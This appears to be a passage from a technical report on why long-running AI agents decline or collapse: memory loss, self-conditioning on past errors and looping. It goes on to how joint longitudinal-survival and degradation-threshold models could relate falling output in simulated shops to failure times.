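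The order of events is also partly built into the agent, because it chooses its actions by reading the record. Song and Cai originally planned to test whether the two failures happened at the same time. They adopted the "record first" explanation after that test failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Newer models still have trouble keeping track of long sequences of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests four kinds of change: setting a value once, replacing it, updating it from its previous value, and copying or swapping values between variables. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two well. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew longer and was close to zero on the hardest problems.

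In a shop, changing a price is the second kind of change. Updating a stock count is the third, because each sale subtracts from the previous count. An agent can avoid the problem by keeping the count in a database, as long as it records every sale.

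## What makes an agent decline slowly, and what makes it collapse?

Slow decline mostly comes from an agent's memory. As the record grows, details drop out of summaries, similar entries displace each other, and the agent keeps using outdated values. Collapse usually starts with an error that the agent fails to correct because it keeps copying a false value or repeating the same action. Experiments support both accounts, though mostly with small models. They also suggest how slow decline can lead to collapse. A worsening memory can make an agent slower to recover from mistakes, and its output may barely change until the agent stops recovering.

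### How memory wears out

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* has the most detailed measurements of slow decline, from a test called AgingBench. In the test, an assistant has a series of simulated conversations (sessions) with one user. The user mentions facts such as a library card number in the first eight sessions, and the researchers ask about them at ten points up to session 50. They compare ten memory systems in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The table shows the share of correct answers at sessions 8 and 50 for three of the systems and for an agent that sees the whole history.

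| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in view | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Search over stored conversations | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Latest session plus a short summary | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

Newer models almost eliminated the decline in the first two rows, but they made little difference to search and none to the summary. The summary was limited to about 2% of the length of the history it replaced, and the model had to choose what to keep before it was given any questions.

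The search system stored every conversation, but after the user mentioned an uncle's library number and a cousin's, the search increasingly returned those entries instead of the right one. The agent then gave someone else's number and rarely said that it didn't know.

When it used search, GPT-6 Luna also gave an outdated value for 54% of the facts the user had revised, compared with 6% when it kept its own notebook.

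Some losses follow a specific event, such as a change of model. At session 30, the researchers replaced the model that maintained the memory and compared each run with a copy that kept the old model. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over summaries from the older Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts missing at session 50 was 64 percentage points higher than in the copies, so a newer model can evidently be worse at this job. In the notebook system, replacing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-4o mini raised the share of missing facts by 18 points, and the opposite swap lowered it by 21, although both effects varied widely between histories. Changing the model did not affect the search stores.

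### Smooth averages and sudden losses

Average accuracy in AgingBench tends to fall gradually, but a single fact can be lost in one step. In one history, the user named a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4. GPT-6 Luna's summary still included it at session 30 but not at session 35. As the summary grew, the line about the brand had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text, and the program cut text from the end of summaries that were too long.

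GPT-4o mini's notebook lost the same fact more abruptly. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. By session 50 the notebook had grown to 126 notes, so an operator who only counted notes at that point would have seen nothing wrong. But the agent now named a brand that the user's old roommate liked.

The sharpest losses involve values that the agent has to work out from many updates. In a separate experiment with 200 sessions, the researchers varied how many versions of a fact the user gave, then asked GPT-6 Luna for the latest version and how many versions there had been.

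| Versions | Latest version, using search | Latest version, whole history in view | Number of versions, whole history in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 83% | 6% |

Search works until a value has more versions than one search returns. A shop that revised a price every week would reach the tenth version in the third month, and its agent might then suddenly start quoting old prices. Each row comes from a separate set of histories, so the table is closer to a horizon curve than to the output path of one run. The last column shows that seeing everything helps little with counting. The researchers suggest storing such values in a structured form and updating them at each change.

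AgingBench measures answers to questions, and its conversations are synthetic. When the researchers put the same questions inside tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy was lower still. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them.

### A false value that stays in use

A single wrong entry can persist as long as an agent keeps copying it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. Each reply had to include the number of records so far. Without intervention, the model got this count right in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

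Serval then altered one of the model's earlier replies so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a correct reminder came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

The error can start without an experimenter introducing it. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and about 63% of all replies contained a wrong count. The model's other work on the same lines, such as adding two numbers, showed no clear change, so an operator who checked only the sums would have missed the problem.

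This is the best experimental parallel to the vending-machine agents that kept assuming their goods had arrived, and to the puzzle agents whose written records went wrong before their actions did. It is a simple case because the model had no tool for checking the count, whereas a shop agent can check its stock once it suspects an error.

The ledger also provides a rare direct measurement of a rising hazard. The model had to flag any code it had seen before, and its hazard of a first mistake on this part of the job rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. But the job had also become harder, because gaps of 150 or 300 steps between repeats were possible only late in the run. False alarms also rose from 1 to 39, perhaps because the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. When codes reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model did no worse late in the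 run than early on.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An LLM continues the text in its context, so if that text is full of mistakes, further mistakes may be more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. To test the effect of past errors, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

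The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the next answer was. The researchers checked only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier mistake in that total didn't count against it. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did much better. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

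Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that seeing an incorrect solution can make reasoning models less accurate. They gave 11 models an incorrect solution and told them to check it before writing their own. On difficult problems from a 2024 maths contest, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88% on those problems, and by at most about six points on three other sets of contest problems. In a further test, they told models that the solution was wrong, and accuracy still generally dropped.

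The two results are compatible. In the running-total task, a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up the numbers again, whereas Cheng and colleagues made their models read the failed attempt. A shop agent in its third month is more like the models Cheng and colleagues tested, since it depends on its own notes and can't redo months of work.

Past errors seem to do less harm in a real agent task than transcripts suggest. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An et al., 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on simulated household chores. Runs without a failed action succeeded 40.1% of the time. When failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record, only 6.7% of runs succeeded. But hard chores produce more failed actions and would have a lower success rate even if past errors did no harm.

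To separate the two, Wang and colleagues paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions into the record without changing anything in the simulated house. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

| Inserted turns | Change in success: failed actions | Change in success: neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
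| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The failures themselves therefore caused a drop of about two to four points, far less than the 33-point gap between the two groups of runs. This drop also didn't grow as the researchers inserted more failures. It probably would have grown if errors led to more errors until the agent collapsed, though three failed turns may be too few to show this.

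### Loops

Loops are a more convincing cause of sudden failure, because an agent makes no progress while it repeats itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that repeat the same text while solving maths problems. When the models nearly always chose the most likely next word, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version.

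One explanation for looping is that repeating something is easier to learn than making progress. Suppose that in the training examples the correct next step follows 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact follows 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four similar ones will spread the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so a model that always picks the most likely option will keep restating it. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect in small models trained on an artificial path-finding task. Choosing words more randomly reduced looping, but the answers were still longer than necessary.

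They also found that each time a model repeats a text, it becomes more confident in repeating it again. A loop may therefore get harder to leave the longer it lasts.

Loops in agents are linked to memory loss. *DeLoop* reports that Qwen3-8B repeated an earlier tool call and got the same result in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history. This rose to 57.3% when summaries replaced the older history. When the record of the latest tool call was removed at 300 points in these runs, the agent immediately repeated the call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was still there.

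This is the clearest experimental link between gradual decline and sudden collapse, since memory fades slowly and a loop can stop an agent at once. But the agent also repeated calls that it could see in its record, so better summaries would solve only part of the problem. A single repeated call counted as a loop, so many of these loops were short lapses. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs with a loop and 12% of those without, but difficult tasks could again explain some of the difference.

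### Causes seen mainly in transcripts

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs to see how often self-conditioning occurs in practice. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% in ALFWorld, the household test that Wang and colleagues used. These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and agents stuck in a loop do that too.

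The evidence on lost tool-call formats is weaker. The o3-mini agent began writing its tool requests as ordinary sentences, and Mittal found unreadable replies in 21% of runs, but neither finding establishes what started the problem. The o3-mini agent may have been copying its own earlier mistake. Similarly, when Sinha and colleagues told models to reason step by step but left the earlier reasoning out of the record, the models copied the short answers they could see and stopped reasoning after a few turns. In the study's main experiments, format errors affected only about a tenth of answers.

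An experiment like Serval's could test this explanation. Researchers could insert one badly formatted request into the records of working agents and count how many return to the correct format.

### How a slow change can end in a sudden stop

A simple model shows why an agent's output can look normal while its ability to recover is failing. Suppose that at each step the agent is either working or confused, and produces nothing useful while confused. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, list three such states, in which an agent loops, drifts off the task or gets stuck. Let *a* be the chance that a working agent becomes confused at the next step, and *r* the chance that a confused agent recovers. Over a long run, the share of time it spends confused is

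*a* / (*a* + *r*).

The table keeps *a* at 0.005, or one lapse per 200 working steps on average, and changes only the chance of recovery.

| Chance of recovery per step | Average length of a lapse | Share of time confused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 33% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 83% |

Halving the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers output by little more than two points, which an operator would hardly notice in noisy daily sales. But it also doubles the length of lapses, so lapse length is an earlier sign of trouble than output.

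Now suppose that the chance of recovery falls in a straight line from 0.2 to zero over 1,000 steps. In a large group of such agents, about 5% would be confused at step 500, 16% at step 900, 34% at step 1,000 and 76% at step 1,200. A single agent would work normally between lapses until it entered one that never ended. Its output would collapse abruptly, even though its chance of recovery had been falling steadily since the first step.

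The experiments make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it, because none of them compared recovery early and late in the same long runs. Serval's reminders show that recovery can depend on whether the agent has the right fact in its context, and summaries remove such facts over time. Harder tasks may also make recovery less likely. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models had to get from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. After a wrong turn, even the strongest models often fell into loops instead of finding a new route. The best model, Gemini 3.1, finished 96% of the easy games but only 29% of the hardest, though these figures don't show how many of the failures were loops.

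The model also doesn't account for repetition reinforcing itself. If each repeat makes a loop harder to leave, an agent could collapse without any earlier decline, just because one lapse happened to last too long.

In either case, shortening lapses helps more than making them rarer. With a recovery chance of 0.001, halving the number of lapses would reduce the time spent confused from 83% to 71%. Restarting the agent after 20 confused steps would reduce it to about 9%, if the operator can recognise confusion and the restarted agent doesn't read the same false note again.

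## How can declining output and time to failure be modelled together?

If an agent's ability to recover wears away before the agent stops, runs with lower output should fail more often. A joint model can test this by estimating each run's output path and its hazard together. The model's association parameter measures how much the hazard changes with output. Medical statisticians developed joint models for patients whose test results worsen before they fall seriously ill or die. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a joint model fitted to the runs of AI agents, so the example shops below are invented.

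### A path and a hazard

One half of the model describes output. Oppong, Rizopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Functional forms in joint models for longitudinal and time-to-event data*, write it as a true path plus noise:

yᵢ(t) = mᵢ(t) + εᵢ(t).

For a shop, yᵢ(t) is the profit that run *i* recorded on day *t*, and mᵢ(t) is what the shop would make on a typical day at that point. The noise εᵢ(t) is daily luck, such as bad weather. The true path has an average part, common to all runs, and a part specific to the run. If paths are straight lines,

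mᵢ(t) = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ)t.

β₀ is the average starting profit and β₁ is the average daily change, while b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are run *i*'s departures from those averages. If the average shop starts at $20 and loses 10 cents a day, a shop with b₀ᵢ = $2 and b₁ᵢ = −5 cents starts at $22 and loses 15 cents a day. Statisticians call these departures random effects and usually assume they follow a normal distribution.

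The other half describes failure:

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) exp(α mᵢ(t)).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of a shop with zero profit, and α is the association parameter. The hazard depends on the true path, so one rainy day doesn't change it. Known features of a run, such as the size of the agent's memory, can enter the exponent as extra terms.

Suppose that a shop earning $20 a day has a hazard of 0.2% a day, and that each $5 of lost daily profit doubles the hazard. Then α is −0.139 per dollar (−ln 2 / 5), and the baseline hazard is 3.2% a day. The table also shows the results if α is zero and every shop has a hazard of 0.2% a day.

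| True daily profit | Daily hazard | Chance of lasting 30 days | Same chance if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.2% | 94% | 94% |
| $15 | 0.4% | 89% | 94% |
| $10 | 0.8% | 79% | 94% |
| $5 | 1.6% | 62% | 94% |

Each row holds profit constant for the 30 days. When profit falls in a straight line and the baseline hazard is constant, a formula in Baghfalaki, Ganjali and colleagues (2024), *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal Measurements and Time-to-event Outcomes Using BUGS*, gives the chance of surviving to day *t*. With *k* equal to α times the daily change in profit, it is

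S(t) = exp(−h(0)(eᵏᵗ − 1)/k),

where h(0) is the hazard on day 0. For the slow fade, which loses 15 cents a day, *k* is 0.0208. About 51% of such shops would last 100 days, compared with 82% of shops that stay at $20.

*A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (2026) notes that the joint model splits into two separate models when α is zero. Shops with declining output would then stop no more often than steady ones. The decline would still cost the owner money, but it would not help predict failure.

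A nonzero α doesn't prove that low profit causes failure. An out-of-date price list could both reduce profit and leave the agent stuck. In that case, raising profit by finding cheaper goods wouldn't change the hazard.

### Why two separate analyses mislead

An operator could instead draw a trend line through the profits and analyse the failure times separately. Failed shops would drop out of the trend line, so it would overrepresent the surviving shops, as the earlier averages did. Suppose profit stays at $20 in half the shops and falls from $20 by 15 cents a day in the rest, with the hazards above. The shops still open on day 100 then average about $14.24, compared with $12.50 if no shop had stopped, so the decline looks about a quarter smaller than it is.

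The problem gets worse as the association gets stronger. In simulations of lung patients, *Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal patient-reported outcomes and survival* (2026) found that events happened earlier when the association was stronger, which left fewer measurements per patient.

In medicine, this correction raises the philosophical question of whether it makes sense to ask how a patient's test results would have developed after death. Tsiatis and Davidian (2004) mention this question in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* but leave it aside. The question is easier for agents, since an operator can often restart a stopped shop.

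Relating profit to failure times is also difficult. The operator needs the true profit of every open shop at the moment one of them fails, but has only the last recorded figure. Suppose true profit varies between shops with a standard deviation of $3, and daily noise has the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the records is then noise, and a $5 drop in recorded profit would seem to raise the hazard by about 41%, even though a true $5 drop doubles it. If the operator checks monthly, the figure may also be weeks old. Tsiatis and Davidian credit Prentice with showing in 1982 that carrying the last value forward biases the results.

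Smoothing the profits first and then using the smoothed paths to predict failure is better, but it doesn't fully solve either problem. The smoothing doesn't account for why some paths end early, and the second step treats the estimated paths as exact. According to a comparison in *Modelling longitudinal and time-to-event data*, this two-stage method handles noise but not the loss of data from failing subjects, and only the joint model handles both.

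### One likelihood for both kinds of data

Fitting a joint model means finding values for β₀, β₁, α and the other parameters under which the recorded profits and failure times would have been likely. For one run, the likelihood is

Lᵢ = ∫ [∏ⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | bᵢ)] × hᵢ(Tᵢ)^δᵢ × exp(−∫₀^Tᵢ hᵢ(u) du) × p(bᵢ) dbᵢ.

Here bᵢ is the run's own starting level and slope, yᵢⱼ is its profit at check *j*, and Tᵢ is the day it ended. The indicator δᵢ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it was censored.

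The product in square brackets is the probability of the recorded profits, given a particular path. The next term is the hazard on the day of failure, and it equals 1 for a censored run. The exponential is the probability of surviving until that day. p(bᵢ) measures how common such a path is among all runs. Nobody knows a run's true starting level and slope, so the outer integral averages over all possible values. Multiplying the results for all runs gives the full likelihood.

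The same bᵢ appears in every term, so each kind of data helps in modelling the other. A shop that failed on day 12 may have only two weekly readings, too few to show a trend, but if α is clearly negative, the early failure is some evidence that profit was low or falling.

Tsiatis and Davidian explain that this formula assumes the decision to stop a run can depend on anything in the data, but not on unrecorded traits of the run that are related to failure. An operator who closes shops when their recorded profit looks poor meets this condition, but one who closes them because the agent's emails sound odd may break it, unless the oddness is also in the data. The same condition applies to the timing of readings, so an agent that files its own sales reports and skips them when confused would break it.

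The straight-line path is also a simplification because it fixes a run's trend from the first day, whereas a real shop's trend may change when a summary drops an important fact or the operator changes the model. Curved paths help, and some joint models add a term that varies randomly over time to account for good and bad periods. Tsiatis and Davidian warn that these are harder to fit.

### From AIDS trials to current software

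In the 1990s, AIDS researchers debated whether they could judge a treatment by its effect on the CD4 count, a count of immune cells, instead of on survival, which would make trials much shorter. The substitution works only if the treatment's whole effect on survival passes through the count, leaving no separate effect once the count is in the hazard formula. An operator could similarly ask whether a new memory system's effect on failures comes entirely from improving the agent's output.

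Clinics measured the count only at visits, and the measurements were noisy. Tsiatis and Davidian trace joint models for such data back to 1992, and several early methods worked in two stages. Wulfsohn and Tsiatis (1997), in *A joint model for survival and longitudinal data measured with error*, estimated the longitudinal and survival parts together by maximising a joint likelihood. They argued that this improved on both two-stage methods and the direct use of recorded values. Later tutorials often treat their paper as the starting point, and *A Tutorial for Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data in R* (Cekic, Aichele and colleagues, 2019) calls it the first description of the joint model.

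Free software has since made the method fairly routine. Rizopoulos (2014), in *The R Package JMbayes for Fitting Joint Models*, fitted a model to 312 patients with a liver disease, of whom 169 died or received a transplant. A doubling of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was associated with a 2.7-fold rise in the hazard. The fit took four minutes, so computing time shouldn't be an obstacle for anyone with the resources to run agents for simulated months.

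The method has spread slowly outside medicine. Cekic and colleagues found few uses in psychology, although their example, the decline of mental speed with age, closely resembles a gradual decline in output. *Adressing Separation* (2026) applies a joint model to trainees who drop out of vocational courses.

*Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos, 2026) describes current joint models that can also handle several outputs at once, recurring events, and competing kinds of failure, any of which can end a run. For an agent running a shop, the outputs could be daily sales and the accuracy of its notes, the recurring events could be lapses, and the competing failures could be bankruptcy and endless loops.

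### Level, slope, shortfall or variability

In the general form, the hazard can depend on a feature of the path other than current profit. That feature replaces mᵢ(t) in the exponent, and each choice of feature describes a different way for an agent to fail.

| Link | What raises the hazard | Agent behaviour it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | Low profit now | An agent with poor notes that is more likely to get stuck until the notes improve |
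| Slope | A fast fall, at any level of profit | An agent that loses facts with each summary faster than it can replace them |
| Accumulated shortfall | All the profit missed so far | Unpaid bills or unsold stock that pile up until the agent can't manage them |
| Variability | Erratic profit around a normal average | An agent whose lapses are getting longer |

Two shops might both earn $10 on day 100, when $20 would be normal. One has earned $10 a day since it opened. The other earned $20 a day until day 70 and then fell steadily. A model that links hazard to the current level of profit gives them the same hazard. Linking hazard to the slope puts the second shop at greater risk, while linking it to the accumulated shortfall puts the first at greater risk, because it has missed about $1,000 of profit and the second only about $150. An owner with time to inspect one shop would therefore choose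 differently depending on which link the model uses.

The links also differ in how the hazard responds to a recovery. If the hazard depends on current profit, it falls as soon as profit returns to $20, but if it depends on the accumulated shortfall, it stays raised until the shop makes up the loss. A lagged link uses output from a set number of days earlier, which would suit an agent that neglects its orders one week and has empty shelves the next.

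JMbayes2, the program that Oppong and colleagues use, divides the accumulated total by the time elapsed by default, which can change the meaning of a link. A shop that has missed $5 a day for ten days gets the same value as one that has missed $5 a day for a hundred days. That may be right for notes of constant poor quality, but it is wrong for debts. If a shop fails exactly when its money runs out, a first-crossing model describes the failure more directly than any of these links.

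An ordinary joint model assumes that every run is equally noisy, so modelling variability takes an extra step. Oppong and colleagues measure how far each reading lies from the fitted path and treat that distance as a second output. The software in *FastJM* (2026) instead estimates variability and its link to the hazard in a single model. This link is worth testing on agents because, in the simple model of lapses and recovery, lapses lengthen well before average output falls much.

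Oppong and colleagues show how much the choice of link can affect the results. They tried eight links between the white blood cell counts of 680 brain tumour patients and the patients' survival. When they used the current count, each additional unit was associated with a 1.1% higher hazard, but the data were also compatible with no association. When they used the average count since the start, each additional unit was associated with a hazard about 5% higher, and the interval excluded zero. The interval for the link based on the curvature of the count's path also excluded zero, while the other six included it. Because they tried eight links on the same data, the two clear results are weaker evidence than they would be alone, and they meant the comparison as an illustration.

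Using two links together can also help. Among the liver patients that Rizopoulos studied, both the level of bilirubin and its slope were associated with the hazard. At the same current level, a patient whose bilirubin had risen by 50% in a year had a hazard about 2.9 times that of one whose bilirubin was stable.

### Updating a prediction during a run

An operator who has fitted a joint model to past runs can use it to estimate a new run's chance of surviving to a later day, and can update the estimate after each check without refitting the model.

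Suppose half of all shops make a steady profit of $20 a day, while the other half start at $20 and their daily profit falls by 30 cents each day. The noise in daily profit has a standard deviation of $4, and the hazard doubles with each $5 lost, as before. The operator records profit on days 10, 20 and 30.

| Day | Recorded profit | Chance that the shop is fading | Chance of lasting 30 more days |
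|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | $18 | 52% | 89% |
| 20 | $16 | 61% | 83% |
| 30 | $12 | 92% | 68% |

By day 30, a fading shop would typically make $11 and a steady one $20, so a reading of $12 is strong evidence that the shop is fading. The forecast falls because the shop is now more likely to be fading and because a fading shop is in more danger on day 30 than it was at the start. The shop's survival to day 30 is weak evidence against fading, and without any readings it would have lowered the chance of fading from 50% to about 48%.

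If α were zero, the readings would still reveal the fade, but the last column would stay at 94% throughout.

An ordinary joint model allows for a range of starting levels and slopes, but some versions sort subjects into a few hidden groups, each with its own typical path and hazard. *A Dynamic Joint Latent Class Model For Longitudinal and Survival Data* (2026) describes a model that combines such groups with individual variation. Groups may suit agents well. In the original Vending-Bench, one of the Gemini 1.5 Flash runs made all of that model's sales, and a bell-shaped spread around an average run would not describe that pattern.

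Forecasts for a single subject can be very uncertain even with plenty of past data. For one liver patient, Rizopoulos's model gave a 70% chance of surviving another 2.4 years without a transplant, with a 95% interval from 20% to 95%. Forecasts for a single shop are likely to be at least as uncertain if the model is fitted to fewer failures than the 169 in that study.

### What five runs can and cannot estimate

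In several of the business simulations, each model had five runs. Suppose an operator has five shops, each with 100 daily readings whose noise has a standard deviation of $3. Those readings are enough to estimate each shop's slope to within about 2 cents a day and to measure the noise well.

It is much less informative about the next shop. If the five slopes have a standard deviation of 10 cents a day, the 95% interval for the average slope extends about 12 cents either way, so an average loss of 10 cents a day could be due to chance. The true standard deviation between shops could be from 6 to 29 cents a day.

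The hazard is harder still to estimate. Even if all five shops last the full 100 days, a constant hazard of 0.6% a day remains plausible, and at that rate 45% of shops would fail in that time.

The association parameter can hardly be estimated from five runs, because they yield at most five failures. *Remote monitoring of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis using wearable sensors* calculates how many deaths a study of this fatal nerve disease would need to detect a similar association. The calculation assumed that each extra point on a scale of patients' abilities cuts the hazard of death by 12%, and that scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Under these assumptions, the study needed 30 deaths for a 92% chance of detecting the association.

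A drop of one standard deviation on that scale nearly doubles the hazard. The association in the invented shops is about as strong if their true profits vary by $5. With five failures, a similar calculation gives only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an association of that strength. A typical 95% interval for the effect of a $5 drop would run from a slightly lower hazard to one almost five times higher. Even this is optimistic, because when the fifth shop fails, no other shop is left to compare it with.

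In a tiny sample, the best-fitting α can also be infinite if the poorest open shop happens to be the next to fail every time. Statisticians call this separation. *Adressing Separation* offers a correction that keeps the estimate finite, but it can't make up for having so few failures.

Advice from medical statistics is similar. Rizopoulos gives a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 failures for every parameter in the hazard half of the model, so five failures are too few to estimate even one. In simulations for an intensive-care study, *Joint modeling of multivariate longitudinal data and the dropout process* found that estimates of the average trend, which was truly −0.25 per unit of time, were too high by about 0.2 with 100 subjects and almost unbiased with 500. *Joint models in big data* recommends a joint model over a simpler survival model only when there are at least about 200 patients.

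Pooling runs from different AI models provides more failures to analyse but changes what α means. Weak models tend to earn less and go bankrupt more often, so pooled data can show a strong association between profit and failure even if, among runs of the same model, those with lower profit are no more likely to fail. Giving each model its own baseline hazard solves this, but then only models with at least one failure contribute to the estimate of α. In E-Commerce Bench, only four of the 18 models would contribute.

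More runs of one agent would be better. In the mixed group where half the shops lose 15 cents a day, about a third would fail within 100 days, so an operator would need roughly 90 runs to see 30 failures.

### What agent researchers have modelled so far

Researchers have applied parts of this method to agents. Bogdanov and colleagues let the hazard take a different baseline value at each step and change with the experimental conditions, but their data don't track output over time. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) comes a little closer to the full method, since its survival models of conversations include measures of how far the text has drifted.

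Zhao gives each task its own unobserved multiplier on the hazard, called a frailty, because some tasks are harder than others. Repeated runs help to estimate how much tasks differ. Zhao notes that in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task had the same result in every run, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. So the tasks seem to differ in difficulty by more than their length explains. But the data include only each run's final result, so they can't show whether an agent's work declined before it failed.

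The closest thing to a joint model seems to be the monitoring system in *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026), which combines 20 signals from working agents into a health score out of 100 and forecasts the score eight hours ahead. Over 15 days, the system made 380,227 forecasts for six agent setups. The best method got the direction of change right 76.8% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have done equally well. Liu recorded only two episodes of degradation, far too few to estimate how the score relates to failure.

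The 24 bankruptcies in YC-Bench and E-Commerce Bench could support a first attempt, since they would be enough for one or two parameters by Rizopoulos's rule. But agents in these tests go bankrupt when they run out of money, so the rules partly build in an association between profit and failure. A failure condition that doesn't involve money, such as a long stretch without a working tool call, would be a fairer test of whether declining output comes before a breakdown.

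## When is failure the end of a decline, and when is it a separate shock?

In a joint model, low profit makes failure more likely, but no level of profit makes it certain. A shop that runs out of money, however, fails at that moment, whatever its hazard was the day before. Reliability engineers directly model failures that happen when a declining quantity reaches a limit, and they usually model sudden failures as a second possibility. For example, a tyre can fail because its tread wears down to an unsafe depth, or because something sharp punctures it before then.

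An operator who knows whether a shop failed from a gradual decline or a separate shock can make better predictions and choose a better repair. The shop's state just before the failure is a better guide to which happened than the date of the failure, which is often unreliable.

### The earlier of two times

Lemoine and Wenocur (1984), in *On Failure Modeling*, describe a part that wears out at a partly random pace while shocks strike it at random times. The part fails when its wear reaches a limit or when a fatal shock arrives, so its failure time is

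T = min(T_decline, T_shock).

Lehmann (2009), in *Joint modeling of degradation and failure time data*, surveys this family under the name degradation-threshold-shock models. If fatal shocks arrive at a constant rate λ, regardless of wear, the chance of lasting beyond time *t* is

S(t) = exp(−λt) × P(T_decline > t).

The part has to escape the shocks and also stay clear of the limit.

*A random shock model with mixed effect* (Mercier and Pham, 2014) covers three ways a system can fail: wear, a fatal external shock, and a sudden internal breakdown. Its example is a cable car, whose cable corrodes and whose pulley can break without warning. Each trip strains both, so the two risks rise together even though neither part damages the other.

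### How long a shrinking cash balance lasts

Suppose an operator closes a shop when its cash falls to a set limit. The shop starts $400 above the limit and loses an average of $4 a day, with a daily standard deviation of $10. Its cash follows a random walk with a steady downward drift. Clark and colleagues note that many models of wear assume damage never decreases. That assumption suits tyre tread but not cash, because even a failing shop makes money on some days.

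Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models in which failure is the first time a random process reaches a limit. For a random walk with drift, in its continuous form, the failure time follows the inverse Gaussian distribution:

f(t) = x₀ / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(x₀ − dt)² / (2σ²t)).

Here x₀ is the starting distance from the limit, *d* the average daily loss and σ the daily spread. The mean is x₀/d, or 100 days. The standard deviation is √(x₀σ²/d³), which is √(400 × 100 / 64), or 25 days.

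The forecast changes with the balance. A shop with $200 left lasts another 50 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 18 days. In this model, that forecast is the same whether the shop lost the first $200 slowly or quickly.

Lu's 1992 thesis, *The use of degredation measures in assessing reliability*, which Meeker supervised, also defines failure as a set level of degradation and works out the failure times from repeated measurements. In the approach that Lu and Meeker published in 1993, each unit follows its own smooth path, and the randomness is in how fast different units decline. If a shop's cash followed a straight line exactly and stood at $200 on day 50, the operator would know that it would reach the limit on day 100. Under the random walk, chance would still affect the cash over the next 50 days.

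Records from many shops can show which description fits better. If luck causes the differences, the spread in cash between shops grows with the square root of time, from $50 on day 25 to $100 on day 100 (ignoring closures). If the shops have different fixed rates of loss, with a standard deviation of $1 a day, the spread grows in proportion to time, from $25 to $100 over the same period.

A profitable shop can also fail through bad luck. If a shop gains an average of *g* dollars a day, its chance of ever reaching the limit is exp(−2x₀g/σ²) by Lee and Whitmore's formula. With a gain of $1 a day and the same $10 spread, that chance is 0.03% for a shop that starts with $400 and 37% for one that starts with $50. Shops that start with little money tend to fail early if they fail at all, so their hazard is highest near the start and then falls.

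### The same average life, but different predictions

The stopping shops described earlier never decline, but each has a 1% chance per day of a fatal shock. They also last 100 days on average, but the standard deviation is about 100 days instead of 25.

| | Steady cash loss | Constant shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average life | 100 days | 100 days |
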